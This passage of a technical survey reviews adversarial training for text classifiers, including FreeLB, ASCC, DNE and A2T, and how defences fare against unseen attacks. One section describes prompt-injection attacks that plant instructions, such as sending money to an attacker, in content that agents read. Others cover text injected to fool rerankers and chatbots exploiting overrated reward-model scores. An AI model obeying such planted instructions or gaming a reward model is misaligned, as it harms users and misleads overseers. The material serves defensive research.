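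Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used the method to improve accuracy on ordinary text and did not offer it as a defence. They pointed out that the perturbed vectors do not match any word and that an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Much of the later work on perturbed word vectors also aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

### FreeLB: more training from each search

A K-step PGD search needs K forward and backward passes through the network, whereas an ordinary training step needs one. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, found a way to get more out of those passes. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the word vectors can also compute the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Plain PGD training uses the weight gradient only at the end of the search, while FreeLB uses it at every step:

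1. Start from a small random perturbation of the word vectors.
2. At each of K steps, compute the loss, add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total, and move the perturbation uphill within a ball of radius ε.
3. After the last step, update the weights once with the total.

FreeLB trains the classifier on K perturbed versions of each text with about as much computation as one PGD search. It still needs roughly K times as many passes as ordinary training, so the extra versions are "free" only in comparison with PGD.

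Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. If different parts are off at each step, every step attacks a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues kept the same parts off for all K steps. On one small dataset, this raised the median accuracy over five runs from 87.1% to 88.1%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training, but the results varied by more than a point between runs.

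On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa, a later network of the same type, from 88.5 to 88.8. These were useful gains in accuracy in 2019, but they are not evidence of resistance to attacks. Zhu and colleagues also measured robustness to perturbed vectors, by running 2,000 steps of PGD around each text and recording how far the loss rose. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary training and 0.00014 after FreeLB. Both are far too small to change a typical label, which suggests that the balls were much smaller than the distance to another word.

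The FreeLB paper claims that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can alter only text. This holds if the ball contains the vectors of every word the text attacker may use. If a synonym lies outside the ball, FreeLB never trains on it.

FreeLB is still used, though the computation it requires remains a drawback. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on judging the logic of an argument separately from its content. On the smaller of the team's two networks, FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as a method based on KL divergence that requires less computation. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to the larger network.

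### From a ball to the hull of a word's substitutes

A vocabulary is finite and a ball contains infinitely many points, so nearly every point in it corresponds to no word. Many balls are also too small to reach any other word. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used a radius of 5 to compare their trained networks. A change of that size, spread evenly over 239 words, moves each word's vector by about 0.3. That is around 2% of a typical vector's length, which is about 16 after their rescaling.

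Enlarging the ball brings in synonyms, but the ball extends equally far in every direction. In one set of embeddings trained without adversarial perturbations, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", so a ball large enough to contain the synonyms of "good" may also contain its opposite. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to make perturbations easier to interpret by allowing only directions that lead towards existing words, but they still used the ball to limit distance.

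A more precise choice is the convex hull of a word and its permitted substitutes, which is the set of all weighted averages of their vectors. If "charming" lies at (0, 0), "delightful" at (2, 0) and "quaint" at (0, 1), their hull is a triangle with an area of 1. The smallest upright box around the three points has an area of 2, and a circle centred on "charming" that reaches "delightful" has an area of about 12.6.

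Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, made this comparison with real word vectors flattened to two dimensions. On average, the hull covered 29.2% of the area of the smallest box and 8.4% of the area of the smallest ball. Flattening understates the difference, because the hull of a word and eight synonyms extends in at most eight dimensions and so has no volume in a space of 300 dimensions.

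#### ASCC

The method of Dong and colleagues, adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC), searches this hull. It represents each word by a mixture

v = w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>T</sub>v<sub>T</sub>

where v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>T</sub> are the vectors of the word and its substitutes, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. PGD would have to project the vector back into the hull after every step. ASCC instead adjusts one unrestricted number for each substitute and converts these numbers into weights with the softmax function, which always gives positive values that add up to 1. The mixture therefore can't leave the hull.

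For each batch of texts, ASCC takes ten gradient steps to find the mixtures of substitutes that change the classifier's output most. The search penalizes entropy, which is zero when one substitute has all the weight and highest when the weight is spread evenly. The penalty therefore favors a mixture of 98% "quaint" and 2% "delightful", which is close to a real substitution, over an even blend of the two. The classifier then trains to label the original text correctly and to give similar probabilities for the perturbed text.

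Dong and colleagues tested an LSTM on long movie reviews with a genetic search for harmful synonyms. Accuracy under attack was 1.0% after ordinary training, 20.1% after training with a ball around each word, and 79.0% with ASCC. Clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.5%. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but it lost more clean accuracy, falling from 92.2% to 77.5%, which almost tripled its errors on ordinary reviews.

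Part of the protection comes from the word vectors. Each training step moves the vectors of all the substitutes in the mixture, whereas training on one attacked sentence moves only the vectors of the words in it. Dong and colleagues froze the vectors that ASCC had produced and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. The LSTM was 73.4% accurate under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for the same network with standard vectors.

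#### Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, had already combined random sampling with a search inside the hull. Their method (DNE) draws the weights for each word from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random positive numbers that add up to 1. One setting of the distribution controls whether the draws fall near a single word or near the average of all of them. From each random mixture, DNE takes several gradient steps towards a higher loss and trains on every point along the way.

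DNE also samples when it classifies a new text. It makes 16 copies, replaces each word's vector in each copy with a random mixture of the vectors for the word and its synonyms, and averages the outputs, giving more weight to confident ones. If an attacker has replaced "charming" with "quaint", DNE draws mixtures around "quaint", and these may include "old-fashioned", which was not on the list for "charming". To prepare for this, DNE trains with a larger hull that includes synonyms of synonyms, with less than half as much weight on these as on direct synonyms.

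On long movie reviews, the full method had 75.4% accuracy under a genetic attack. In separate tests, accuracy fell by 45.0 points without the larger hull, by 34.6 without the gradient search and by 9.4 with one random copy instead of 16. Even a single copy is random, so an attacker who sends the same text twice may get different answers. This noise makes it harder for the attacker to rank words and compare candidates, so it may account for some of the measured protection.

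| Network and task | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, long movie reviews | Ordinary | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, long movie reviews | DNE | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| LSTM, news topics | Ordinary | 92.5% | 9.8% |
| LSTM, news topics | DNE | 91.9% | 89.5% |
| BERT, whether one sentence follows from another | Ordinary | 90.5% | 19.9% |
| BERT, whether one sentence follows from another | DNE | 89.3% | 61.6% |

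Most of the networks in these experiments are small and old by today's standards, so the figures are better evidence about the choice of region than about current classifiers. The tests also favoured the defender, because ASCC and DNE trained on synonym lists from the same published source that the genetic attack used. The attack therefore tried few substitutions that training had not covered.

### Attacking sentences as training proceeds

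Searching over real sentences avoids vectors that match no text, but the search has to try replacements one after another. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T ("attacking to training") to make this fast enough for training. A2T runs one ordinary epoch (one pass through the training set), then three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, it shuffles the training texts and uses them to attack the current classifier until the number of successful attacks reaches 20% of the training set size. The classifier then trains on the original and attacked texts together, weighting the two losses equally.

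Image researchers usually generate new attacks for every small batch. This is difficult with text because many attacks use a second network to check that the meaning hasn't changed, and that network takes up memory the classifier also needs. A2T instead generates its attacks once per epoch, so by the end of the epoch they are based on a slightly outdated version of the classifier.

A2T also simplifies the attack itself. Where TextFooler needs one pass through the classifier per word to rank the words, A2T computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every word's embedding in a single forward and backward pass, and scores each word by

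importance = sum of the absolute values of its gradient

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, cites tests in which gradient ranking performed about as well as other rankings with less computation. A large gradient identifies a sensitive word but doesn't show which replacement will do harm, so A2T still has to try synonyms one by one from a precomputed list of neighbours. It compares meanings with an encoder that needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's.

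On 1,000 long movie reviews, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack BERT. With gradient ranking, it took 8,760 seconds, and the full A2T attack took 5,988, or about six seconds per review. After BERT was trained with A2T, the attack's success rate fell from 42.9% to 12.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.5%. Accuracy under this attack therefore rose from about 54% to 82%. On short movie reviews, the success rate fell less, from 20.9% to 13.2%.

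The starting rates are low because Yoo and Qi set strict limits on changes in meaning, and TextFooler remained much more effective against the trained classifiers. But more training text alone does not explain the gain, because back-translation with about the same number of extra examples reduced the attack's success rate on long reviews only to 33.1%. Attacking more than 20% of the training set did not further improve BERT's robustness.

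The source of the synonyms affected clean accuracy. In a second version of A2T, the replacements came from BERT, and clean accuracy on long reviews fell to 93.1%. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's replacements fit the sentence but sometimes change its meaning, so the classifier trains on wrong labels. A stronger search can make this worse, because replacing "good" with "bad" raises the loss more than almost any true synonym would.

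Yoo and Qi also measured the distance between BERT's embedding of a sentence and its embedding of the attacked version. Training with A2T reduced the average distance for all six attacks they used.

### Asking a language model for rewrites

*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) uses a language model as the attacker to train a detector of machine-written text. The attacker rewrites machine-written passages, receives the detector's label for each, and uses both the rewrites and the labels to write passages that are harder to detect. The detector then trains on these new passages. This is adversarial training in the full sense because the attacker responds to the detector as it changes.

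Detecting machine-written text avoids the problem of wrong labels, because a language model's rewrite is machine-written even if its meaning changes. The attacking model also rewrites human passages, and the detector learns to label those rewrites as machine-written. A careless paraphrase of a review, however, may turn praise into criticism, which would make its sentiment label wrong.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, trained several detectors together with a small network that sets the weight of each detector's output. They trained the detectors on emulated attacks while the weighting network stayed fixed, then trained the weighting network while the detectors stayed fixed, using separate data for each. When a new post arrives, a language model writes several versions with the same meaning, and the system combines the detectors'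 outputs for all of them. This resembles DNE's averaging over 16 copies, but uses real sentences instead of mixed vectors. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack on hate speech, rumours and extremist content.

Training on a fixed set of rewrites may be enough for some purposes. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), a detector trained on text that a program had paraphrased once kept its performance on text paraphrased twice. Training on twice-paraphrased text improved accuracy only marginally. This was data augmentation, because the program didn't adapt to the detector, so the result doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who tries one paraphrase after another.

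### Cost, realism and the strength of the search

The methods differ in what they search, how much computation they need and whether an attacker could actually send the examples they produce.

| Method | What the search changes | Extra work | Is the result real text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step perturbation | All word vectors, within a ball | About one more pass per batch | No |
| FreeLB | All word vectors, within a ball | K passes per batch instead of one | No |
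| ASCC | Weights on listed substitutes | Ten search steps per batch | Only if one substitute has all the weight |
| DNE | Weights on substitutes and their synonyms | Several search steps per batch, and 16 passes to classify a text | Only if one substitute has all the weight |
| A2T | Whole words, one at a time | About six seconds per long review attacked | Yes |
| Rewrites by a language model | The whole sentence | One generated text per attempt | Yes |

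An epoch of A2T takes longer than six seconds per review suggests, because failed attacks add nothing to the training set. At a success rate of 42.9%, collecting 4,000 attacked reviews, 20% of the set that Yoo and Qi used, would take about 9,300 attempts, or about 15 hours at the speed they measured. Once the success rate has fallen to 12.7%, attacking all 20,000 reviews would take about 33 hours and yield only about 2,500 examples. Running the attacks on several processors can shorten these times. By comparison, Dong and colleagues trained an LSTM with ASCC on long movie reviews in about two hours on one graphics card, though an LSTM is much smaller than BERT.

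Gradient searches over vectors take little compute because they adjust every word at once, and in that sense they are also stronger than a greedy search. Zhu and colleagues ran PGD from 100 random starting points around RoBERTa's embeddings and reached almost the same loss each time, so the search seems reliable within small balls. But the worst vector in a region may be one that no attacker can produce, and training on such a vector wastes effort and sometimes lowers clean accuracy.

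Dong and colleagues tested this trade-off by varying ASCC's entropy penalty, which pushes the search towards real words. Without the penalty, the search could use any blend of synonyms, and a simple network kept 61.6% accuracy under the PWWS attack. A moderate penalty raised this to 75.7%. A stronger penalty raised it to 78.3% but lowered accuracy under the genetic attack from 78.2% to 76.1%, probably because restricting the search too tightly prevents it from finding the hardest cases.

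Training on real synonyms chosen at random, without a search, worked much less well. Zhou and colleagues trained an LSTM this way on long reviews and, as in DNE, averaged its answers over random versions of each review at test time. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 8.1%, compared with 77.2% for DNE.

### Perturbed vectors against rewritten text

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, August 2026) compares perturbed vectors with language-model rewrites in the same classifier. The classifier protects agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by reading web pages, emails and other sources. An attacker can hide an instruction in one of these sources, for example to send money to the attacker's account. The classifier checks each sentence before the agent sees it and removes those it labels malicious.

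A fixed encoder turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A second vector of the same length records how much the embedding of the user's request and the whole document changes when the sentence is removed. A small network uses both vectors to classify the sentence. Only this network is trained, on 24,665 examples.

Liu and colleagues made the perturbed vectors by adding a little random noise to each malicious example, then taking one gradient step towards a higher loss. Each number could change by at most a quarter of the average size of the numbers in its half of the vector. They repeated this for every batch as the network changed. They made the rewrites by having a language model paraphrase each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles. They did this once, before training, so it was data augmentation by the usual definition, although they call both methods adversarial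 training.

A parameter α sets the share of the weight that goes to altered examples, like w in the formula for data augmentation.

The test attacks were much stronger than either kind of training example. Another language model rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt against the defended agent. The tests used two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and AgentDyn's tasks are longer and more complex. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, then the share of these adaptive attacks that succeeded. Without any defence, the figures were 65.8% and 52.5% on AgentDojo, and 46.7% and 35.1% on AgentDyn.

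| α | AgentDojo, vectors | AgentDojo, rewrites | AgentDyn, vectors | AgentDyn, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original examples only) | 57.6% / 8.0% | 57.6% / 8.0% | 36.7% / 8.6% | 36.7% / 8.6% |
| 0.005 | 57.7% / 6.6% | 57.1% / 6.6% | 26.3% / 8.1% | 26.7% / 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 49.4% / 4.2% | 50.5% / 3.8% | 24.7% / 6.9% | 26.1% / 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% / 2.1% | 41.7% / 0.0% | 7.0% / 2.9% | 3.3% / 1.6% |
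| 0.1 | 44.0% / 1.9% | 24.6% / 0.0% | 6.7% / 2.4% | 0.0% / 1.2% |

Up to an α of 0.01, the two methods gave almost the same results. At higher values, the classifier stopped more attacks with the rewrites but also removed more harmless sentences. At 0.1 on AgentDyn, it removed so much that the agent completed no tasks. This probably happened because Liu and colleagues altered only malicious examples, which rewards a classifier for answering "malicious" more often.

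The original classifier had already cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 52.5% to 8.0%, so extra training does not explain most of the protection. It may explain some of the lost tasks, though. With perturbed vectors and an α of only 0.001, the agent's completion rate on AgentDyn fell from 36.7% to 27.3%, and slightly more attacks succeeded. Altered examples with a thousandth of the weight are unlikely to have caused this. The extra epochs or chance are more likely causes, since the baseline classifier had no additional training. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained for the same number of extra epochs on the original examples.

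The best α also depended on the task. Liu and colleagues found that on banking tasks, training on altered examples stopped many more attacks with little or no harm to the agent's work. On tasks involving the software site GitHub, it stopped few extra attacks, and the agent completed many fewer tasks.

Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbed vectors are useful for training even when no sentence corresponds to them. Their results support this for perturbations of whole-sentence embeddings and a small network on top of a fixed encoder. FreeLB's procedure differs because it perturbs the vectors of individual words, and those changes pass through the entire encoder. The results also don't rule out an advantage for rewriting over perturbed vectors, because only the vectors were adapted to the classifier.

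## How the defences fare against attacks they were not trained on

Many of the gains from data augmentation and adversarial training were measured in tests where the attack closely resembled the training examples. Real attackers can change methods. A spammer whose misspellings stop working can try synonyms, or leave the message as it is and add a harmless-looking paragraph. Most defences lose much of their advantage when the attack changes, and some had a smaller advantage to begin with than their test scores suggested.

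### Eleven defences under the same rules

Before 2021, researchers typically tested a new defence against only a few attacks, under limits they chose themselves, and some gave the defence the synonym list the attack would use. Li and colleagues therefore put eleven defences through the same test in 2021.

They trained BERT with each defence, then attacked it with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on 1,000 AG News items and 1,000 long IMDB movie reviews, keeping within their four limits on similarity, synonyms, changed words and queries. To choose the limits on synonyms and changed words, they loosened each one until accuracy almost stopped falling. The attacks and the defences took their synonyms from different embedding tables, but about 70% of the words on the defenders' list also had an entry on the attackers' list, and those entries included 73% of the defenders' synonyms for those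 words.

SAFER and RanMASK both classify many random versions of a text and combine the results. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, and RanMASK hides words at random. FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own version of FreeLB, removes the limit on perturbation size and takes more search steps. Each group of three figures below gives accuracy under TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, in that order.

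| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, under attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5 / 55.9 / 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3 / 42.9 / 39.9% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9 / 45.0 / 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0 / 18.0 / 36.0% |
| Augmentation with stored attacks | 94.4% | 38.6 / 43.3 / 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0 / 16.1 / 7.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8 / 41.2 / 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5 / 40.0 / 38.5% |
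| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6 / 32.9 / 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4 / 22.9 / 21.7% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7 / 28.2 / 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0 / 26.5 / 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2 / 37.0 / 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4 / 14.1 / 11.0% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8 / 26.7 / 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0 / 18.9 / 21.0% |
| None | 94.5% | 19.1 / 23.5 / 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3 / 5.3 / 5.8% |

The remaining three defences, all variants of augmentation or adversarial training, did not come first under any attack.

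FreeLB++ did best overall, but it still misclassified at least nearly half the texts under every attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, plain FreeLB did slightly better. Augmentation ranked third on AG News even though it was the only method trained on the output of an attack. On long reviews, it barely helped against BERT-Attack. The reviews average 208 words, compared with 44 for the news items, so a fixed set of copies leaves out far more of their possible versions.

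DNE and ASCC looked much stronger in their own papers, where training and attack drew synonyms from the same source. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this overlap by giving defences the attacker's synonym list. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. A defender can't normally obtain that list, so the lower figures are more realistic.

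FreeLB++ needs no synonym list, which may be why it did better against an unfamiliar one. Its success also suggests that the usual balls around word vectors were too small to reach other words. Raising the radius from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2% for PGD and from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB. At a radius of 1, the ball no longer limited the search, and the number of steps determined how far it went. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB, then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that further steps move the vectors so far that the classifier learns from inputs that no longer resemble the original text.

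### From swaps to injected text

Training on misspellings gives little protection against synonyms. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) added DeepWordBug's character-level attacks to the training set of DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT. They then tested the model against both DeepWordBug and TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. On short movie reviews, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 17.8% to 22.4%. On tweets labelled with emotions, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 8.3% to 29.5%, while accuracy under TextFooler fell from 5.8% to 4.7%.

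The most systematic study of such transfer, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), tests three kinds of model that give a text a score instead of a label. A retriever finds passages that match a search query, a reranker reads the query and a passage together to judge relevance more carefully, and a reward model scores the answers of a chatbot in training. Scores make a successful attack easy to define: an irrelevant passage ranks first, or an answer that people rejected outscores the one they preferred.

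Their attacks fall into two groups. Swap attacks edit the existing text by changing letters and words at random, using gradients to choose token replacements as in HotFlip, or taking replacements from a language model that fills in missing words. Injection attacks insert new text. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to a good passage and succeeds if the passage's score rises at all. Query injection copies the search query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage then ranks first.

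Separate models were trained on random edits, HotFlip swaps, injected text, one-step PGD perturbations and paraphrases. For the edits, swaps and injected text, training made one altered copy of each text and added a penalty if the copy scored higher than the original. Paraphrase training penalised any difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase. A combined model was trained on all of these except paraphrases.

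The table shows the results for the reranker at medium training strength. The swap columns give the average number of edits an attack needed, counting an attack that failed after 512 edits as 512, so higher is better. The injection columns give the attack success rate, so lower is better.

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
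| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Random edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| HotFlip swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Injected text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of swap helped against the others. Even training on random edits, which need no gradients or second model to produce, made every swap attack harder. PGD training helped less. None of these methods did much to stop injected text, and stronger training could make injections more successful. At the highest PGD setting, 4.86% of query injections succeeded. Injection training almost eliminated injection attacks on the reranker but made it slightly easier to fool with swaps.

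The pattern was similar for the other two models, except that injection training did more than PGD to protect the reward model against random edits, raising the number needed to fool it from 98 to 163. Tamber and colleagues also varied the strength of each kind of training and computed its rank correlation with robustness. This measures how consistently robustness rose with training strength, not how much it rose, and is 1 when stronger training always goes with more robustness. For random-edit training, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.97 against random edits, 0.81 to 0.87 against HotFlip swaps and 0.53 to 0.68 against language-model swaps.

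Paraphrase training did little for any of the models, probably because fluent rewrites contain few garbled words and no irrelevant insertions.

The combined reranker came close to the best specialised model in every column except HotFlip swaps. It also ranked ordinary search results slightly better than before, raising the average score from 61.5 to 62.4. But the combined training included four of the five attacks in the table, or closely related ones. The exception is the language-model swaps, where the number of edits rose only from 88 to 116 and the success rate fell only from 93.8% to 92.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on more attacks.

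Those success rates were high partly because the attacks did not have to preserve a passage's meaning. In one example, 113 language-model swaps turned half of a passage about trees into garbled sentences about coffee and craving, and the passage then ranked first for a query about caffeine. It is debatable whether the edited passage was still irrelevant to the query.

Reward models can also be exploited without a deliberate attack. During training, a chatbot learns to produce whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary and with combined reward models, and had another language model compare the answers. The copies trained with the combined models won about 46% of the comparisons and lost 39% to 43%. This modest gain is evidence of protection beyond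 the attacks used in training.

### Character, word and sentence attacks on harmful posts

Chai and colleagues tested defences on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts with four attacks that work at different levels. DeepWordBug changes characters, and TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler, changes words. TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of a text, then searches for the most harmful combination of the resulting edits. ExplainDrive uses an explanation tool to find the most influential parts of a text and changes them at several levels. The table gives the attack success rates on a collection of 6,425 tweets about news events, some of them rumours.

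| Detector | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| BERT with SAFER | 47.3% | 47.2% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| BERT, after a language model cleans the text | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| BERT, averaged over a language model's rewrites | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
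| Five networks, averaged over the rewrites | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Changing the text before classifying it helped far more than changing the training. A rewrite can remove a misspelling or an odd synonym without the detector having trained on it. Chai and colleagues support the averaging with a bound. If the detector's probability has variance σ² across N rewrites and the original, and its mean lies a distance δ from the threshold on the correct side, then

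P(correct label) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) · δ²)

With a standard deviation of 0.2, a distance of 0.2 and nine rewrites, the bound is 90%. The proof assumes that the outputs are uncorrelated, but rewrites of one post share much of its content and often its wording. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who looks for a post whose rewrites mostly fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

Chai and colleagues trained their full system, which also learns how much weight to give each network and each rewrite, on the first three attacks and then tested it on ExplainDrive, which was new to it. The familiar attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time and ExplainDrive 13.2%. Standard adversarial training came fairly close, at 16.3%, when they used the same five networks and averaged predictions over copies of the text with random synonyms. Much of the protection therefore probably comes from combining many predictions.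 Like the training attacks, ExplainDrive changes characters and words, so it is only partly new. Chai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector, but they describe a single ExplainDrive test set for all the detectors in this comparison. Attacks adapted to the full system might succeed more often.

### When a defence only looks strong

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because something disrupts the search. Researchers first saw the second problem in image classifiers, as obfuscated gradients. If a defence rounds its inputs or adds random noise, PGD gets a gradient that is zero or mostly noise and makes no progress, even though inputs that fool the classifier still exist nearby. A tester can replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients, average the gradient over many runs to cancel the noise, or use an attack that needs no gradients.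 If the gradient-free attack does better than PGD, the gradients were probably misleading.

#### Extreme confidence

Raina and colleagues found that extreme confidence disrupts text attacks in a similar way. If a classifier's score for "positive" exceeds its score for "negative" by 3, the probability of "positive" is 0.953. A synonym that cuts the gap to 2 lowers the probability to 0.881, and a greedy attack uses that drop to decide which synonyms to keep. Multiplying all the scores by 20 makes the gaps 60 and 40, and a computer rounds both probabilities to 1. The classifier's labels stay the same, but the attack can no longer use the probabilities to distinguish useful synonyms from useless ones.

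When Raina and colleagues rescaled DeBERTa's scores in this way, its accuracy under TextFooler on short movie reviews rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. Some training methods have the same effect by accident. One form of adversarial training produced an average confidence of 99.97% and an accuracy under TextFooler of 56.5%. Raina and colleagues traced the high confidence to a step that rescales every training gradient to the same length, which probably keeps pushing the scores apart after the loss is already tiny. Adding that step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%.

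The remedy is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before running the attack. The tester chooses the temperature that makes the probabilities fit a set of clean, labelled texts, attacks the rescaled classifier, and then tests the original classifier on the resulting texts. This reduced the 54.4% to 17.8% and the 56.5% to 18.4%. It worked less well on a classifier that the researchers had made extremely unconfident, with every probability close to one half. For that classifier, they searched directly for the temperature at which DeepWordBug lowered accuracy the most, and accuracy under that attack fell from 32.2% to 22.0%.

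Some gains remain after the check. Raina and colleagues also trained DeBERTa with a temperature of 200, which pushes the scores for different labels further apart. After the same correction, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% without the high temperature, and clean accuracy fell by one point.

#### Votes instead of scores

Defences that combine predictions for many copies of a text can hide the scores in another way. If each copy counts as one vote for a label, a small change to the text often leaves the count unchanged, so the attacker often can't tell whether the change helped. Li and colleagues found that SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it counted votes. They recommend averaging the scores when testing whether a defence works. A tester can also use an attack that needs only the final label.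 Voting may still be useful in practice because it slows down an attacker who has no other access, but the 78.6% figure overstates the protection if the attacker can obtain the scores.

#### Too small a search

A weak search for attacks also inflates measured accuracy. Tamber and colleagues attacked two retrievers with random edits, using two beam searches. The first kept 8 candidates and ran for 128 steps. The second kept 16 candidates, ran for 512 steps, and tried twice as many variants of each candidate.

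| Retriever | Attack success, smaller search | Attack success, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Strong training on random edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The smaller search made the trained retriever look almost safe. A better test increases the search budget until the attack's success rate levels off, or reports how success grows with the budget. Li and colleagues limited queries because almost no classifier stays accurate against an attacker with unlimited attempts. The limit makes their comparison fairer, but their results are little guide to how the defences would fare against an attacker who makes many more queries.

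#### Attacks made against another model

Reusing attacks made against another model can also hide a weakness. Raina and colleagues tested the overconfident version of DeBERTa on TextFooler attacks that had succeeded against the ordinary version. Its accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 18.4% when they corrected its temperature and attacked it directly. Any fixed attack set, including the benchmark AdvGLUE, can hide weaknesses in the same way when the defence is newer than the attacks. Testers can avoid this by generating new attacks against the defended classifier.

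An adaptive attack targets the whole defence. Against a detector that averages over rewrites, for example, the search would run every candidate through the rewriting and averaging steps several times to reduce the randomness, then keep the candidates that lower the final score most. This takes far more computation than running TextFooler with its default settings, which is one reason published tests often leave it out.

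### Language models as classifiers

Large language models can classify text from instructions alone. Hu and colleagues' tests of Jev suggest that such models cope much better with rewording than with inserted text. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, gave a medical passage the top score for relevance even though the passage opened with an order to print a call for killing all humans.

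Attackers can also use language models to write better attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes such attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in four sensitive classification tasks. The altered texts read naturally, kept a similar meaning, and also fooled models that had not been used to create them.

Making a model larger does not reliably make it harder to fool. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters as classifiers and attacked them mainly with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a relative of HotFlip that uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add at the end of a text. On movie reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest in its family less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool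 than one with 124 million. Tamber and colleagues likewise found that, in a family of strong reward models, sentence injection succeeded 0.5% of the time against the model with 1 billion parameters and 2.0% of the time against the one with 8 billion.

Adversarial training helped more than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of clean and pooled texts. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds, and further training brought it below 5%. The protection carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text without gradients, but much less well to GCG attacks that put their tokens in a different position. When GCG inserted its tokens nine-tenths of the way through a text, large models kept most of their protection and small ones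 kept less. When it put them at the beginning, no model kept much, although Howe and colleagues ran that test only once.

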